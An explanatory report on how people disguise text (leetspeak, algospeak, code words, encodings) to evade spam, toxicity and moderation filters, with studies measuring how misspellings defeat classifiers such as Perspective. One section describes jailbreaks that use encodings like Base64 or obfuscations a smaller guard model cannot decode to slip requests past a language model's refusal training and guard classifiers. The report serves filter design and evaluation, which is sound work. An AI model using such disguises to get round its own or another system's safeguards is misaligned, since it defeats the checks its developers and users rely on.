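# Disguised text and content filters: misspelling, algospeak, ciphers and low-resource languages

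## How text filters read, and what a disguise has to achieve

A text filter is a program that decides whether a piece of writing may go through, usually before any person has read it. Mail services use filters to catch spam, forums and social networks use them to catch abuse, and the companies behind large language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer written requests in ordinary prose) use them to catch requests for dangerous help. For decades people have evaded filters by swapping letters for digits, breaking up words, replacing a forbidden word with an innocent one, or switching to another language. This is called obfuscation, which means changing the written form of a text so that a filter misses it but the intended reader still understands it.

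Whether a disguise works depends on how the filter turns letters into a decision, and filters do this in quite different ways. One harmless sentence can illustrate the differences: "Only an idiot would miss this free offer." It is rude enough to interest a forum moderator and pushy enough to look like spam.

### One sentence, four filters

The simplest text filter is the keyword filter, which blocks or flags any text containing a word or pattern from a list. A filter with "idiot" on its list misses "idi0t", spelled with a zero, until somebody adds the new spelling. Early mail filters worked this way, and Brian Hayes points out in *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007) that a rule against "Free softwares!!" does not catch "Cheap softwares!!" Keyword filters also catch harmless text, such as a book club's mention of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Looser patterns make this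 worse. A filter that ignores spaces in order to catch "h e l l" will also find "hell" in "the llama".

A false negative is an unwanted text that gets through, like "idi0t", and a false positive is an acceptable text that the filter flags, like the llama. In *A Plan for Spam*, the essay that made statistical spam filters popular, Graham (2002) measured both for a rule that flagged every email containing "click". The rule caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection, with 1.2% false positives. For a thousand spams and a thousand good emails, that makes 203 false negatives and 12 false positives. Graham considered false positives worse, estimating that for most users losing a real email is about ten times as bad as getting a spam in the inbox.

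Graham replaced written rules with word counts. His program splits about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 good ones into tokens, the units into which a program first divides text (here, roughly words). It counts the tokens and uses the counts to calculate the probability that an email containing a given token is spam. For a new email, it combines the probabilities of up to fifteen of the most informative tokens. It multiplies these probabilities together, multiplies together one minus each probability, and divides the first product by the sum of the two products. Graham set the threshold, the cut-off above which an email is treated as spam, at 0.9. A token absent from the counts gets a probability of 0.4, because a word new to the filter is probably fairly harmless.

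Some invented scores show the effect on the sample sentence. Suppose "free" scores 0.90, "offer" 0.95, and "would", which appears mostly in ordinary letters, 0.20. The other words score a neutral 0.50 and don't affect the result.

| What arrives | "would" | "free" or "fr33" | "offer" or "0ffer" | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | blocked |
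| "fr33 0ffer", first time | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | passed |
| "fr33 0ffer", after recipients report it | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | blocked |

The disguise works for a while and then makes the spam easier to catch. Legitimate senders hardly ever write "fr33", so once half a dozen copies have been filed as spam, the spelling occurs only there, and Graham's program gives it a spam probability of 0.99, higher than the plain word ever had. Spacing a word out works differently, because the program splits "f r e e" into four one-letter tokens, none of them much use as evidence.

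A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive or otherwise unwanted. Engineers train it on many comments that people have labelled, adjusting the model until its scores fit the labels. The best-known example is Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, trained a later version on 38 million labelled records. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Unlike Graham's filter, a toxicity classifier can take account of word order and context, so it can give different scores to "only an idiot would miss this" and "I was an idiot to miss this".

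Most such models cut text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, in which a common word has its own entry and a rare one has to be assembled from parts. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four. OpenAI's help pages, which put the average English token at about four characters, warn that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can all produce different tokens. A small misspelling can also break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, as in "doctro" for "doctor", an example from *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer changes a model's behaviour. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that changing one character disturbed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word disturbed only 1.0 to 1.7. A person sees one altered letter in "idi0t", but the model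 may receive several fragments that have little to do with insults. Partly for this reason, Lees and colleagues built their version of Perspective to work from bytes, the raw units in which computers store characters.

The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold. In The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to software for comment sections, the default is 0.8. If the sample sentence scored 0.85, its writer would get a warning and a chance to revise. A revision under 0.8 would appear at once, and one still over it would go to a human moderator. The software cannot distinguish a more polite revision from one that lowers the score by spelling "idiot" as "idi0t".

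*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in any real comment section. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a comment on a real site is 80% likely to be toxic. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones. In a test set of 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments, it flags 450 toxic comments and 25 harmless ones, so nearly all its flags are correct. On a site where only 20 comments in 1,000 are toxic, the same classifier flags 18 toxic comments and 49 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold catches more disguised insults but also flags more harmless comments. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against using it for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

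The fourth arrangement protects a language model, and the text is a request to that model. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for two hundred versions of the sample sentence to post under strangers' photographs. Refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline certain requests, may stop this. It in effect puts the filter inside the model itself. Guard models are separate classifiers that check what goes into the language model or comes out of it. The best-documented ones check for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and would not block a rude advertisement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both layers for the Astra model, along with a third that looks for misuse afterwards.

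Guard models have thresholds and make errors, like any other classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. An earlier design, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's draft scheme for grading jailbreaks uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones slip past. This margin can be wide. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions going to a less capable model, and a redrawn boundary later cut those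 diversions by about 85% in the company's tests.

### The two-reader condition

A disguise aimed at any of these filters has to keep the filter from detecting the meaning while letting the intended reader recover it. Doing only one of these is easy, since random letters will get past a keyword filter and plain English will reach the reader. Graham based his optimism about filtering spam on the second requirement, because spammers "have to deliver their message, whatever it is".

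Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe the condition using the linguist Herbert Clark's distinction between the people a speaker addresses and bystanders who overhear. On a moderated platform, the addressee is human and the bystander is an algorithm. Fillies and colleagues call this an inversion of classical cryptography, which keeps human outsiders out but lets a machine with the key decipher the message. A disguised post has to be understandable to any human who comes across it but not to the machine. This helps defenders, who don't need to steal a key because thousands of strangers already know whatever is needed to understand the post.

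It also limits how far the writer can go. Hayes discusses a web page's calculation that one drug name can be spelled in about 600 quintillion ways. Swapping letters for lookalikes gives only 62,424 of them. The rest come from inserting arbitrary characters between the letters, and Hayes objects that neither people nor software could readily make out most of those. Hayes's own estimate, counting only spellings a person could read, is "at least a million". That is still plenty, and people cope well with lookalike characters. *Breaking the boundaries*, a paper on how people recognise words, describes an experiment in which readers responded faster to MATERIAL after briefly seeing M4T3R14L than after a comparison string.

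Substituting words makes a message harder for its intended reader to understand than substituting letters does. Fillies and colleagues took twenty sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered them by seven methods at five strengths. It took an average of 2.7 code words (ordinary or invented words in place of ones that a filter might catch) for half the sentences to escape detection by one small language model. But a single code word reduced correct reconstruction of the original to 40%. Detection presumably held up better because the rest of the sentence still revealed the topic. However, language models played both the filter and the intended reader, and none belonged to a community with its own slang. People who share a hobby or a running joke should be able to follow text with many more code words, as the paper's theory predicts.

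### When the addressee is the machine

Spam and disguised posts are meant for people to read, while a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to do what its safeguards should prevent, is meant for the model. The disguise must still get past the safeguards, but only the model has to be able to read it. For example, almost no one can read a message in Base64, a public standard for rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but a capable model can, and its safety training may never have covered Base64.

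The two readers are also much more alike. Where refusal training is the only safeguard, they are the same system, and the disguise has to leave the request understandable to the model without triggering a refusal. Where a guard model screens requests, it is usually smaller than the model it protects, so a disguise that only the larger model can decode may get through. But a jailbreaker, unlike a spammer, needs a reply, and the reply can reveal what the request was for. Cunningham and colleagues therefore have their guard model judge each reply together with the request that produced it.

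Disguised text is also harder for the model to understand. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy was 74.2% when the questions were in plain form, but fell to 49% and 32.3% under two methods of disguise. The gap between the two methods is worrying because it suggests that someone patient could find another that reduces accuracy less.

### From bulletin boards to chatbots

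In the 1980s, users of bulletin board systems, the dial-up forerunners of web forums, developed leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits and symbols that resemble them, as in "h3llo". According to one theory, they wanted to get past the operators' text filters, though leetspeak also showed who belonged. Researchers reported the first trainable spam filters in the late 1990s, and Graham's essay followed in August 2002. By then spammers were already respelling words; MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) mentions "FREEE Offer" and "un$ubscribe".

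Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, the same year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. In the early 2020s journalists began to write about algospeak, words that people alter or substitute on social media to avoid real or supposed automatic moderation. Chatbots then brought refusal training and, more recently, guard models. The older tools are now in decline. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and cites falling demand for a standalone tool.

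People who build or evaluate a filter face the same tasks in much the same order, regardless of who or what the disguised text is addressed to. They first need to know the disguises and who uses them, then measure how much each disguise weakens the filter, since some have very little effect. The next step is to restore ordinary spelling where possible, then extend the filter to disguises that this can't undo, which include code words, encodings and languages that barely appear in the training data. They then need to test the filter against people who keep trying after the first refusal before deploying it, and have someone monitor how it affects everyone else.

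## Who disguises text, and in what forms

Someone selling pills, a bully and a sex educator can all use the same misspelling to get past a filter. They have different aims and need different numbers of people to understand them, and the size of their audience largely determines which disguises they can use.

### Five kinds of writer

Spammers want strangers to click a link or buy something, and so few respond that spammers have to reach enormous numbers of them. These strangers haven't agreed on a code beforehand, so spam relies on spellings that anyone can read at a glance, such as "fr33", and has little use for code words. The sender can't misspell the link or phone number, because it has to work.

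Abusers want a particular person or group to read the insult, and when the target is one person, they often know what that person will recognise. Some put the insult in an account name, where it appears beside everything they post. ADL's *Extremists Are Using a Range of Techniques to Exploit TikTok* describes white supremacist accounts whose names contained misspellings, digits in place of letters, and pairs of words with their initials swapped. One profile carried a threat in Morse code. Crude tricks like these can last for a while. According to J-Wire's *Hate in plain sight*, the monitoring group CyberWell found 64 TikTok accounts using a violent antisemitic slogan with two initials swapped, and TikTok removed most of them after CyberWell reported them.

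Extremist groups have to reach both members, who know the codes, and possible recruits, who don't yet. They may also be worried about the police. The news site Worldcrunch explains how far-right groups use dog whistles, expressions with a second meaning that only insiders are supposed to catch, to say things that could otherwise get them prosecuted. In three days, two researchers found more than 1,800 German-language TikTok accounts spreading them. But a group that speaks only in code can't attract new members. Risius and David found that around 87% of the connections between Agartha, a far-right TikTok network, and other networks on the site ran through mainstream hashtags. Outsiders then pick up the material without understanding it. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a "gnome hunting" joke that many people joined in with because they didn't understand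 its antisemitic meaning. Some of them later deleted their videos and apologised. A filter can therefore receive the same post from a committed extremist and from a teenager copying a joke.

People avoiding state censorship want to discuss politics with their fellow citizens and stay out of prison. A human censor may read whatever the filter lets through, so it helps if the writer can deny the hidden meaning. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) gives a Chinese example, "narrow-necked bottle", which in Mandarin sounds much like President Xi Jinping's name. The writer can claim to have meant a real bottle, which makes prosecution awkward. Such terms don't last, because the authorities learn them and users have to invent new ones.

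The remaining group, probably the largest on social media, is people who fear that a platform will suppress posts that break no rule. They include sex educators, comedians, book reviewers and journalists, and most of them want as many viewers as possible. On TikTok an algorithm also chooses which videos to recommend, so the linguist erynn young (who writes the name in lower case) describes algospeak in *@lgosp3@k* as a way both to avoid algorithms and to benefit from them.

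Like spammers, these users are limited in how they can disguise text because they want to reach a wide audience. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which works in 32 languages, disguises words on TikTok with symbols, numbers and asterisks. It avoids code words because they can be specific to one language or group, as its audience manager Erika Marzano explains in *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs can get around TikTok's content moderation system*.

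### The forms

Each row of the table shows a disguised version of the same harmless message, "free pizza". In *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), the linguists Calhoun and Fawcett drew up seven categories from TikTok posts. The last column gives the nearest match among them.

| Form | Example | What changes | Stage of the filter it defeats | Calhoun and Fawcett's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
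| Symbol or digit substitution | fr33 p1zza | Some letters become lookalikes | Matching against a list; often the split into familiar tokens too | Nonletters |
| Inserted punctuation or spaces | f.r.e.e p i z z a | Extra characters break up the word | The split into tokens, and any list of whole words | Nonletters |
| Respelling by sound | phree peetza | The letters, but hardly the pronunciation | List matching, and any step that only turns digits back into letters | Phonological innovation, spoonerisms, orthographic reanalysis |
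| Abbreviation | fr pzza, or FP | Letters disappear | List matching; a classifier has little left to score | Orthographic reanalysis, in part |
| Emoji | free 🍕 | A picture replaces the word | List matching, and any classifier that discards emojis before scoring | Nonletters |
| Paraphrase | a Neapolitan flatbread at no charge | All the telltale words, but not the meaning | List matching, and a classifier that leans on particular words | Lexical replacement |
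| Code word | free umbrellas | The literal meaning | Every stage, unless the context gives it away | Lexical replacement, innovative morphology, sound templates |

Calhoun and Fawcett sorted disguises by how people make them, so their categories don't fully match those of a filter's builder, who cares about what the software would have to undo. Their "nonletters" category covers digits, inserted spaces and emojis, which are different problems for a filter. A programmer can write a short rule that turns 3 back into "e", but no such rule can determine whether a pizza emoji means pizza, a party or something that the writer and a few friends have agreed on.

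Several of their other categories, by contrast, pose much the same problem for a filter. Hughes and colleagues, including Calhoun and Fawcett, give the examples of "seggs" for "sex", which applies a sound change that English already has; "woke smeed", which swaps the initials of "smoke weed"; and "ouid", which respells "weed" with a French word. In each case the letters the filter looks for are missing, but a person who says the term aloud will usually understand it.

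"Unalive", used for dying or killing, belongs to the morphology category because it adds a common English prefix to an adjective. "Cornucopia" for "homophobia" is an example of the sound templates, with the same number of syllables and rhythm as the word it replaces. A filter has to treat both as code words, since neither contains an altered spelling of the original word. But they are much easier for a reader to understand than "umbrellas" for pizza, because the prefix or the rhythm hints at the meaning.

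young lists some forms that have no row in the table, including gestures, mouthed words and foreign words such as the French "phoque" (a seal), which an English speaker hears as a swear word. The oddest is the disclaimer. Some TikTok users caption a video of a person in a swimsuit "fake body", in the hope that the moderation system won't count it as nudity. They hide nothing, and the text is a message to the filter itself.

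People also layer disguises. "Lesbian" became "le$bian", then "le$bean", and then "le dollar bean", which contains only ordinary words. A filter that turns "$" back into "s" can handle the early versions but not the last.

### Extremist codes under one TikTok video

In VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe examined the comments under a single TikTok video, posted by the Daily Mail in January 2025. The video showed Elon Musk's speech at President Trump's inauguration, including an arm gesture that set off a long argument about its meaning. By 26 January it had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. The researchers collected comments by hand and sorted them into general praise for Musk, comments in languages other than English, "us versus them" remarks, and coded far-right speech.

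Most of the codes were made of harmless parts. The number 88 stands for the Nazi greeting "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, and one commenter mentioned watching the video 88 times. Others posted black, white and red squares as a flag, quoted a German marching song, or respelled German slogans by ear. A keyword filter could list the respelled slogans, but it could hardly block the number 88 or a red square. Some commenters explained the codes to newcomers, which helps the movement recruit but should also help moderators recognize the codes.

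The study gives no counts, so it can't show how common coded comments were, or whether the codes kept them online. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe could read only comments that TikTok had not removed, and these included Nazi greetings in plain spelling from accounts with swastikas in their names. The coded comments may have stayed up simply because moderation was slow or lax.

A disguised form such as the ninja emoji reveals little about who wrote it. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe found commenters using the emoji to spread hatred of Black people, while Hughes and colleagues found Black TikTok users substituting it for a word they use among themselves. A filter that learned the emoji from the hateful comments would also flag the Black users' posts. While researching TikTok, young came across no hateful algospeak but expected that it existed. Researchers' findings evidently depend heavily on whose posts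 they read.

### Algospeak as its users explain it

The word "algospeak" combines "algorithm" and "speak". It seems to date from 2021 and became widely known in April 2022, when Taylor Lorenz wrote about it in The Washington Post. The habit is older than the word. In 2018 the internet researcher Emily van der Nagel was already using "Voldemorting", after the Harry Potter villain whose name people avoid, to describe leaving a name out of a post so that it doesn't attract unwanted attention. In a 2022 poll reported by Forbes, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get round moderation. Adam Aleksic's 2025 book *Algospeak* extends the word to any change in language that digital platforms cause, a definition too broad to be useful for building filters.

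The most detailed account of why people disguise text comes from interviews with TikTok creators in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023). The researchers began in June 2022 by collecting 70 well-known examples from news stories and from posts on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok, including "clock app" for TikTok, "swimmers" for vaccinated people and "panini" for the pandemic. They searched TikTok for each term, excluded videos that used it literally, such as videos of people swimming, and wrote to 198 of the remaining creators.

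Nineteen creators agreed to interviews of about half an hour each. Fifteen lived in the United States, sixteen were white, and all were between 19 and 32. They had between 14,000 and 554,100 followers. Everyone in the group already used algospeak and had an audience to lose, so the interviews can explain why such people use algospeak but not how many other people use it.

Most of the nineteen had received notices from TikTok that a video had broken a rule, such as those on harassment or nudity. Some had temporarily lost the ability to post, or had lost an account. They considered all the videos harmless, and the interviewers agreed. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, wrote out the word "harassment" in a video, and TikTok removed it for harassment. The creator said that such a video stayed up if the word was disguised.

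Five of the nineteen also believed that TikTok had shadowbanned them, that is, hidden their posts from other users without telling them. One said that a video on LGBTQ issues reached other users' feeds only on the eleventh attempt, by which time it contained a lot of algospeak.

Some creators had reasons besides fear of punishment for using algospeak. Five said that their audiences found it funny. Three had come into the study through their use of "blink in lio", a spoonerism of "link in bio", in videos promoting a business, a product or a coaching service. Their motive resembled a spammer's, though their viewers had chosen to watch. Six complained about having to use algospeak, and one said that avoiding the moderation software took more time than making something helpful.

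Most of the creators had concluded that TikTok searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords, and that it was learning to catch substitutes. Several had noticed that a popular substitute stopped working after a while, and one explained that people moved to "seggs" because TikTok could detect "s3x". Some went on to emojis, whispering and hand gestures. The creator who explained "seggs" guessed that algospeak works about 90% of the time, so people may keep using a disguise even if they expect it to fail one time in ten.

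### Two hundred thousand Chinese videos

In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) directly measured what people did, without relying on their memory as interviews do. Zhao used Chinese "movie recap" videos, in which a narrator retells the plot of a film. These videos suit this kind of study because their creators usually alter only the captions and not the spoken words, and because the plots often involve murders, weapons and police.

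Zhao found 96 YouTube channels that made such videos and downloaded 200,913 of the videos, all posted before 2025. At least 73 of the channels also existed on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with far more followers there. Zhao used software to extract the on-screen captions, then had a version of the language model GPT-4o, trained on a few examples, pick out possible disguised words and suggest the originals. Zhao checked the suggestions by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

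The dictionary covers only one form of disguise, in which letters from a word's romanised spelling replace some or all of its Chinese characters. For instance, 精灵 ("elf") becomes 精L, because the second character is pronounced "ling". Zhao left out emojis, missing words and code words, so the figures understate the total.

About 80% of the channels altered some words, but only 15% of the videos contained any alteration. For each topic, Zhao calculated the alteration rate by dividing the number of times words from the dictionary appeared in disguise by the total number of times they appeared, disguised or not.

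| Topic | Times altered | Times left plain | Alteration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.47% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.23% |
| Police | 8,391 | 255,548 | 3.18% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.65% |
| "Most", "first" and similar | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.79% |
| Money | 2,677 | 240,813 | 1.10% |

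Across all fifteen of Zhao's topics, creators altered about 90,000 of 3.3 million uses of the listed words, or 2.7%. Even words about killing appeared undisguised more than 94% of the time. If a plain "kill" reliably kept a video from being seen, creators would surely have learned to avoid it. But channels differed widely, and 30% of them altered more than a tenth of the listed words.

Besides words for poison and weapons, creators disguise "most" and "first", because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best" and platforms have written the ban into their own rules. Film recaps are not advertisements, yet their creators disguised such words 10,082 times. To find out what creators might be afraid of, Zhao restored the original words in a sample of captions and ran it through two commercial programs that warn creators about sensitive terms. In one program, advertising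 law was the most frequent reason for a warning. But together the programs flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered in the sample, and they raised thousands of warnings about words that creators had left alone.

Zhao expected creators with sponsors to be more cautious, because they had more to lose. But the 498 videos with an embedded advertisement had a lower alteration rate, by 1.26 percentage points after allowing for caption length and differences between channels. Compared with videos that the same channels posted on the same day without an advertisement, sponsored videos altered superlatives more often (3.0% against 2.2%) and police words less often (1.3% against 3.3%). So creators seem to have followed the published rule more closely where it applied, though 498 videos is a small sample for inferring motives.

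Politically sensitive names hardly appear in the dictionary. Zhao suspects that creators avoid those subjects. If so, counting disguised words would miss the strictest censorship. Creators who upload one version everywhere tend to write for the strictest platform, so captions on YouTube contain disguised words that were probably meant for Douyin.

### Are the words really filtered?

TikTok reported taking down 150 million videos between July and September 2024, 120 million of which its automated systems had flagged. It is hard to establish whether an ordinary word in a harmless video can trigger automatic removal because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, there is no public list of words for creators to check.

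The creators' best evidence is the official notices, which prove that TikTok took action but not that a particular word was the cause. The paired cases, such as the "harassment" videos, are better evidence about the cause, but they are still anecdotes, since the two versions may have differed in other ways and people remember the disguise that worked. Shadowbanning is even harder to prove, because a video can also get few views simply because it is dull.

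The interviewers found firmer evidence while looking for people to interview. When they searched TikTok, three of their 70 terms, including the fairly mild "ouid", returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a helpline number. TikTok had evidently blocked searches for some code words, but this doesn't show that it also removed or hid videos containing them.

Academics tend to side with the creators. Kendra Calhoun told Yates (2024), in an article about self-censorship on TikTok and similar sites, that algorithms may wrongly classify posts as inappropriate. But Calhoun and Fawcett found that disguising words had spread to posts at little risk of censorship, where people did it to be creative, to comment on society or to show which side they were on. Hughes and colleagues mention users disguising words on Tumblr, which they say does not monitor text.

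Some users doubt that platforms punish plain language. Three of the nineteen creators thought people might be mistaking low view counts for punishment, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Grierson (2026), in *Say what?*, a student newspaper column, argues that the supposed restrictions may not exist. Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill "unalive"*, believes that platforms do punish plain language, but concedes that in some places people may only perceive censorship, and that nobody is willing to test whether it is real.

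The platforms agree with the doubters. A TikTok spokeswoman told The New York Times in 2022 that such fears were misplaced and pointed to popular videos on sex-related subjects. Douyin has published guidance for merchants that includes examples of algospeak to avoid. Its vice-president Liang Li, quoted by Zhao, said that the word restrictions apply only to e-commerce and that unofficial guides had spread a rumour that people need to write 米 ("rice") for "money". Douyin officials also say that the company can recognise altered sensitive words. If all this is true, algospeak is both unnecessary and useless on Douyin. But platforms have good reason to deny hiding harmless posts, and outsiders cannot check the claims from either company's statements.

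To test this properly, researchers would post many pairs of videos that differed in one word, from similar accounts and in random order, then compare removals and views. The interviews and Zhao's captions cannot replace such a test, because the interviews contain no controlled comparison and Zhao observed no moderation decisions.

Both sides are probably partly right. With a toxicity classifier, a word can push one borderline post over the threshold and make no difference to another. That would fit both the creator who called moderation the "luck of the draw" and the thousands of recaps that leave "kill" undisguised. People who can't see how such a system works would naturally conclude that the word was forbidden.

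Disguising a word can make sense even to someone who thinks the risk of writing it plainly is small. Suppose a creator earns $2,000 a month and sees one chance in a thousand that a plain word will cost a month's income. The expected loss is $2, and typing an asterisk takes a second. If the video then does well, the creator credits the asterisk. A creator who always disguises the word would never learn from doing so that there was no filter, so a platform that stopped filtering a word tomorrow should expect to see the disguised version for years.

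The habit also harms people who use software to hide posts about a painful subject. Dash points out that they will see those posts anyway, because the posts no longer contain the filtered word.

It also makes disguised spellings weaker evidence against a message than "fr33" was for Graham's spam filter. A filter that counted "seggs" against a message in the same way would mostly flag posts by sex educators.

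## What altered spelling does to a trained classifier

An extra "i" in "idiot" makes a large difference to many toxicity classifiers, even though they don't depend on a list of forbidden spellings. This is because of how the word is processed before the model scores it.

### How one letter removes the evidence

Many classifiers of the 2010s looked up each word in a fixed vocabulary, where every word had its own row of numbers. People had labelled many comments containing "idiot" as toxic, so after training, the row for "idiot" raised a comment's toxicity score. The misspelling "idiiot" had no row of its own, so the classifier used the row for unknown words. That row also stood for rare surnames, foreign words and other typos, so it was poor evidence of toxicity.

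Suppose a toy classifier starts every sentence at −2, adds a weight for each word, and turns the total *x* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−x). "Idiot" has a weight of 4 and "not" a weight of −0.5. All other words, including unknown ones, have a weight of 0.

| Sentence | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | 2 | 0.88 |
| You are an idiiot | −2 | 0.12 |
| You are not an idiot | 1.5 | 0.82 |

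The misspelled insult gets a harmless score, and the denial scores almost as high as the correctly spelled insult. Real classifiers also use word order and context, so they may still detect a misspelled insult from the rest of the sentence, but a short comment may contain no other clues.

An inserted dot interferes slightly earlier, when a program divides the text into words. These programs usually split at punctuation, so "mo.ron" becomes "mo", a dot and "ron", and the classifier hasn't learned to associate either half with insults. Models that build rare words from smaller parts don't need an entry for unknown words, but the parts of a misspelled insult are similarly weak evidence.

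### Nine phrases on a demonstration page

The best-known demonstration came soon after Perspective's launch. Its website gave a toxicity score, as a percentage, for any phrase a visitor typed in, and offered sample phrases about climate change, Brexit and the American election. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered the insulting words in nine of these samples by hand, doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or adding dots or spaces. They also added "not" to the original phrases. They recorded the website's scores for the altered spellings on 24 February 2017, with no access to the model or its training data.

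| Word in the sample phrase | Altered to | Plain | Altered | Plain, with "not" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | idiiot | 84% | 20% | 73% |
| stupid | st.upid | 86% | 2% | 74% |
| stupid (in another phrase) | stuipd | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| moron | mo.ron | 80% | 13% | 65% |

Altering the spelling lowered the nine phrases' scores by an average of 72 percentage points, though any reader would still recognise the insults. Adding "not" lowered them by an average of only 9 points, and every negated phrase scored between 65% and 84%. Perspective evidently depended heavily on particular words, much like the toy classifier.

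Hosseini and colleagues also found that most misspelled or random words scored 34%, as would be expected if the program treated them all as the same unknown word, though nobody outside Google could check this. A spelling that lowered the score of one phrase was likely to lower the score of another, so someone could compile a dictionary of altered insults and reuse it. The same pattern helps defenders, because a spelling reported in one comment is worth fixing for all comments.

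The demonstration showed that a deployed product could give an easily readable insult a score that few sites would act on, but not how often this happens. Hosseini and colleagues tried alterations until one worked, and they noted that Perspective was "somewhat robust" to random changes in toxic words. The phrases were also short, with one or two words carrying most of the insult, and the scores came from one version of the model.

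### Seven hate-speech classifiers

In a larger test, described in *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven published hate-speech classifiers, two of which worked from short sequences of characters and five from words. They then used simple programs to alter the hateful comments in each test set. One swapped two letters inside each word, another replaced letters with digits, and another removed all the spaces.

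The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of hate speech a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The table shows four of the seven classifiers. The figures after the arrows are for versions retrained on altered examples.

| Classifier and training data | Plain | Swapped letters | Digits for letters | Spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based, simple (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.75 |
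| Character-based, neural (Wikipedia) | 0.75 | 0.55 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 0.76 |
| Word-based, neural (Twitter) | 0.76 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Word-based, another design (Twitter) | 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.66 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.02 |

The word-based classifiers did far worse. Removing the spaces made them fail completely, because the whole comment became a single unknown word. When Gröndahl and colleagues also added "love" to the end, it was the only recognisable word, and all five scored 0.01 or less. The character-based classifiers fell to 0.52 and 0.55 on the same text.

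Unknown words can also make a classifier look better than it is. One of the seven correctly classified 89% of a set of offensive tweets as rude but not hateful, while four others scored between 23% and 40%. But its vocabulary was small. On average, it failed to recognise more than 40% of the words in each tweet, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text. Tests of a filter should therefore count the words it doesn't recognise as well as measure its accuracy.

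### Retraining on altered examples

The obvious remedy is adversarial training. Developers add altered examples to the training data with their original labels, so that the model learns that "idiiot" is also an insult. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, distinguishes two forms. In the black-box form, developers train a general-purpose model on altered text. In the white-box form, they build the alterations into the training objective of a particular model, for example by choosing the changes that harm its performance most.

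Retraining on altered text works better when the alteration is predictable. Gröndahl and colleagues always replaced a given letter with the same digit, so a retrained model had already seen the altered form of every common insult. Retraining raised the score of the first word-based classifier in the table from 0.09 to 0.77. Their program also swapped letters at random, which produced some spellings that were not in the training data, and the same classifier improved from 0.27 to only 0.67. Removing the spaces turned every comment into a new word that would never occur again, so retraining did not help.

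Hosseini and colleagues had already objected that it isn't practical to train on every variant of every word. Counting the variants of a single word supports their objection. If the first and last letters of "stupid" stay fixed, adding, dropping or replacing one letter between them, or swapping two neighbouring letters there, gives 233 spellings. Two such changes give well over ten thousand, even without using digits or dots.

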